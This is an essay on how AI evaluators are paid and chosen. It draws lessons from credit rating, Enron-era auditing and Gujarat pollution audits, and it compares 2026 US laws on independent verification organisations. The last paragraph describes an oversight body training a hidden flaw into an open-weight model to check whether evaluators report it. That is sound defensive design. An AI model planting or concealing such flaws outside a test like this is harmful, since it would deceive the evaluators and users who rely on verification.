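Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that packaged mortgages into securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. If one agency would not give a package the top grade, AAA, the bank could try another. The commission that investigated the crisis for the US government found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded. The ratings were too high partly because the agencies' models badly underestimated the chance of a nationwide fall in house prices. But an agency that corrected its model before its rivals did would have lost customers.

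The remedy that would have changed this most was a board to assign rating agencies to new securities of this kind. The Senate voted to create it in May 2010, but the final law only told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study the idea, and the SEC never adopted it. Banks still choose and pay their raters, although the agencies face closer supervision.

Accounting had a similar scandal when the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. In 2000, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling many such services to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors' work and gets its money from compulsory fees on public companies. But companies still choose and pay their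 own auditors. In 2019, the accounting firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty after its staff used leaked information, some of it from a former PCAOB employee, to learn which of its audits the board planned to inspect.

AI evaluators are in a weaker position than accountants, who have thousands of possible clients. An evaluator that earns its living equally from five frontier developers would lose a fifth of its income if one of them stopped hiring it over a harsh report on Heron.

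Kalkar and colleagues therefore want to stop developers from paying their evaluators directly. Developers would pay a compulsory fee into a pooled fund, and a separate administrator would choose the evaluators. A company could object to an evaluator with a conflict of interest or the wrong qualifications, but it could not choose one itself. The fund would keep a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block. Evaluators would earn no more for a favourable result or for finding extra failures.

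The best evidence for this approach comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and colleagues describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Under the usual system, factories hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid the auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

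The researchers introduced the changes together, so we can't tell which mattered most. Smoke is also much easier to measure again than a model's ability to help a terrorist. Still, the experiment suggests that many auditors will tell the truth if their income does not depend on hiding it.

Companies that pay into a pooled fund can still put pressure on it. American drug companies have paid fees toward the government's review of their products since 1992. They don't choose their reviewers, but Congress has to renew the programme every five years, and before each renewal the regulator negotiates its performance targets with the industry. AI companies could similarly lobby to keep a fund too small for serious tests.

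The administrator's choice of evaluators could also weaken independence. Kalkar and colleagues cite Center for Democracy & Technology research that found "much cultural or social entanglement" between current evaluators and developers' staff. A committee of people who all know each other might keep choosing evaluators who share their views, even if no developer had a vote. Rotating the work among qualified evaluators would help, but only if there were more of them.

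### What the new laws require

Independent verification organisations (IVOs) are licensed outside bodies that would check whether an AI system meets stated requirements. Several American states have passed laws on them or on AI auditors, and Congress is considering its own. Kalkar and colleagues compare the most important ones:

| Measure | Status | Whom it covers | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
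| California SB 813 | Law since September 2026 | Organisations that want to be IVOs | They must show expertise, independence and documented methods to get the state's designation; developers need not use them |
| California AB 1405 | Law since September 2026 | AI auditors | They must register with the state by 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026 | Large frontier developers | An independent audit every year from 2028 |
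| FRONTIER AI Act (federal) | Bill introduced in July 2026 | Very large frontier developers | An assessment every six months by an IVO licensed through the Commerce Department |

The two California laws are meant to make evaluators more trustworthy, but they don't require developers to be evaluated. A developer that volunteers for an IVO's evaluation can presumably choose which designated body to use. Under Connecticut's pilot programme, which will approve up to five IVOs, a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in some lawsuits. This gives more companies a reason to take part, but it also encourages them to look for the IVO with the easiest evaluation.

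Illinois requires audits but leaves the auditor dependent on the client. Charnock and colleagues quote the law as requiring a large developer to "annually retain a third party" for the audit, so the developer hires the auditor. The auditor must be competent and financially independent of the company. That presumably rules out shareholdings and other business with the company, but not the audit fee, so Illinois has copied roughly what accountants do now.

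The federal bill is stricter than Illinois's check on a company's own safety plans, because its IVOs would have to verify that developers were actually mitigating catastrophic risks. Kalkar and colleagues mention no pooled fund in this bill or the other measures, so developers would probably pay the IVOs under this bill too. The bill's main weakness may be political. The Commerce Department ordered the export controls on Fable 5 without publishing its evidence, and if it also licensed the evaluators, an IVO that contradicted the Commerce Secretary might worry about its licence. CAISI, the department's underfunded testing centre, would develop the standards.

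None of the four measures compared has separate rules for open-weight developers. Illinois and the federal bill base coverage on the developer's size, so OpenAI would face the same audits whether or not it published a model's weights, while a university or small start-up would be exempt. This is formally fair, but verification suits closed models better. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the exact version and use that the IVO examined. A closed model's developer controls when the version changes, whereas an open-weight model may have thousands of modified versions within months, and no evaluation of the original would cover them.

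Suppose a hospital has fine-tuned an open model to summarise its records, and its insurer begins to require verification. The hospital would have to pay for an evaluation of its own version, while a hospital that rented Heron might be able to rely partly on an evaluation Heron's developer had paid for. Some hospitals would switch to Heron for that reason alone. Regulators could reduce this problem by publishing the evaluation of the original open model and requiring the hospital to test only its changes.

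### Whether a market of private regulators would help

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose in *Regulatory Markets* that governments license private bodies to regulate AI developers. They argue that governments lack the expertise to write good technical rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves do not answer to the public. A government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate, and require every AI developer to buy regulation from a licensed private regulator. The regulators would write the detailed rules, check that their clients followed them, and compete to find better and cheaper methods. The government would monitor the results and withdraw the licence of any regulator that failed to achieve the outcomes.

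This would partly solve two problems with ordinary licensing. Officials would only have to judge whether the results were good, and a newcomer with an unusual but safe method could look for a private regulator willing to accept it. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which might prefer to choose its regulator rather than have one imposed, but that has no bearing on whether the argument is sound.

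Thomas Metcalf objects that capture may only move to another level. Developers could capture the private regulators they pay, and those regulators could become an industry with its own reasons to capture the government office that licenses them. Credit rating shows how this could happen. The SEC recognised certain agencies, banks chose among them, and competition was supposed to reward accuracy. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011) that the two established agencies' ratings became less accurate as a third large agency, Fitch, grew.

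Hadfield and Clark can reply that the government in their system would measure outcomes and punish failure, which the SEC mostly did not do. That is a good answer for harms that happen often enough to count. If one private regulator's clients leaked customers' data twice as often as everyone else's, officials would notice within a year or two. But a lax regulator might have a perfect record on biological attacks for ten years because nobody had tried one. For catastrophic risks like this, the government would have to check the private regulators' methods directly, and would need much of the expertise that the proposal was supposed to make unnecessary.

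Capture at a higher level might still be easier to detect, since watching five private regulators is less work than watching every developer. The more serious problem is that developers who choose their own regulator can shop for a lenient one. If the government assigned regulators, developers couldn't do this, but regulators would also compete less to find better methods. A compromise would be to let developers choose regulators for everyday risks and have the government assign them for catastrophic ones.

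### Government tests and public replication

A government can test models itself, as the British and American institutes do. A public institute has no fee to lose, can handle military secrets, and could get a legal right to see models before their release. The main threat to its independence is its own ministers. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that even the body that designates IVOs might be better off outside government, where it would have more protection from political changes, budget cuts and limits on salaries. Their example is ABET, the nonprofit that accredits American engineering degrees. A government institute could get some of the same protection from a director with a fixed term, a legal duty to publish results on a schedule, and joint tests with another country.

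Anyone who doubts a published result on an open-weight model, such as CAISI's on DeepSeek, can repeat the test without the developer's permission. To repeat OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss in full, however, outsiders would need OpenAI's own training techniques and a great deal of computing power, although METR did review the methods behind those tests. Adan and colleagues add that even open systems depend on infrastructure that a few firms control.

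Replication comes too late to stop a dangerous release, and it reveals little about the most advanced closed models. A developer can also publish only the models it expects to do well.

Open models would be very useful for testing the evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues recommend borrowing a practice from forensic laboratories, which sometimes mix test samples into their analysts' ordinary work without telling them. An oversight body could train a hidden flaw into an open-weight model and send it to several independent verification organisations (IVOs) as if it were a routine job. It could tell some of them that the model came from a large company that might hire them again. If those IVOs reported the flaw less often than the others, the oversight body would have direct evidence that the prospect of more work was affecting their judgement.
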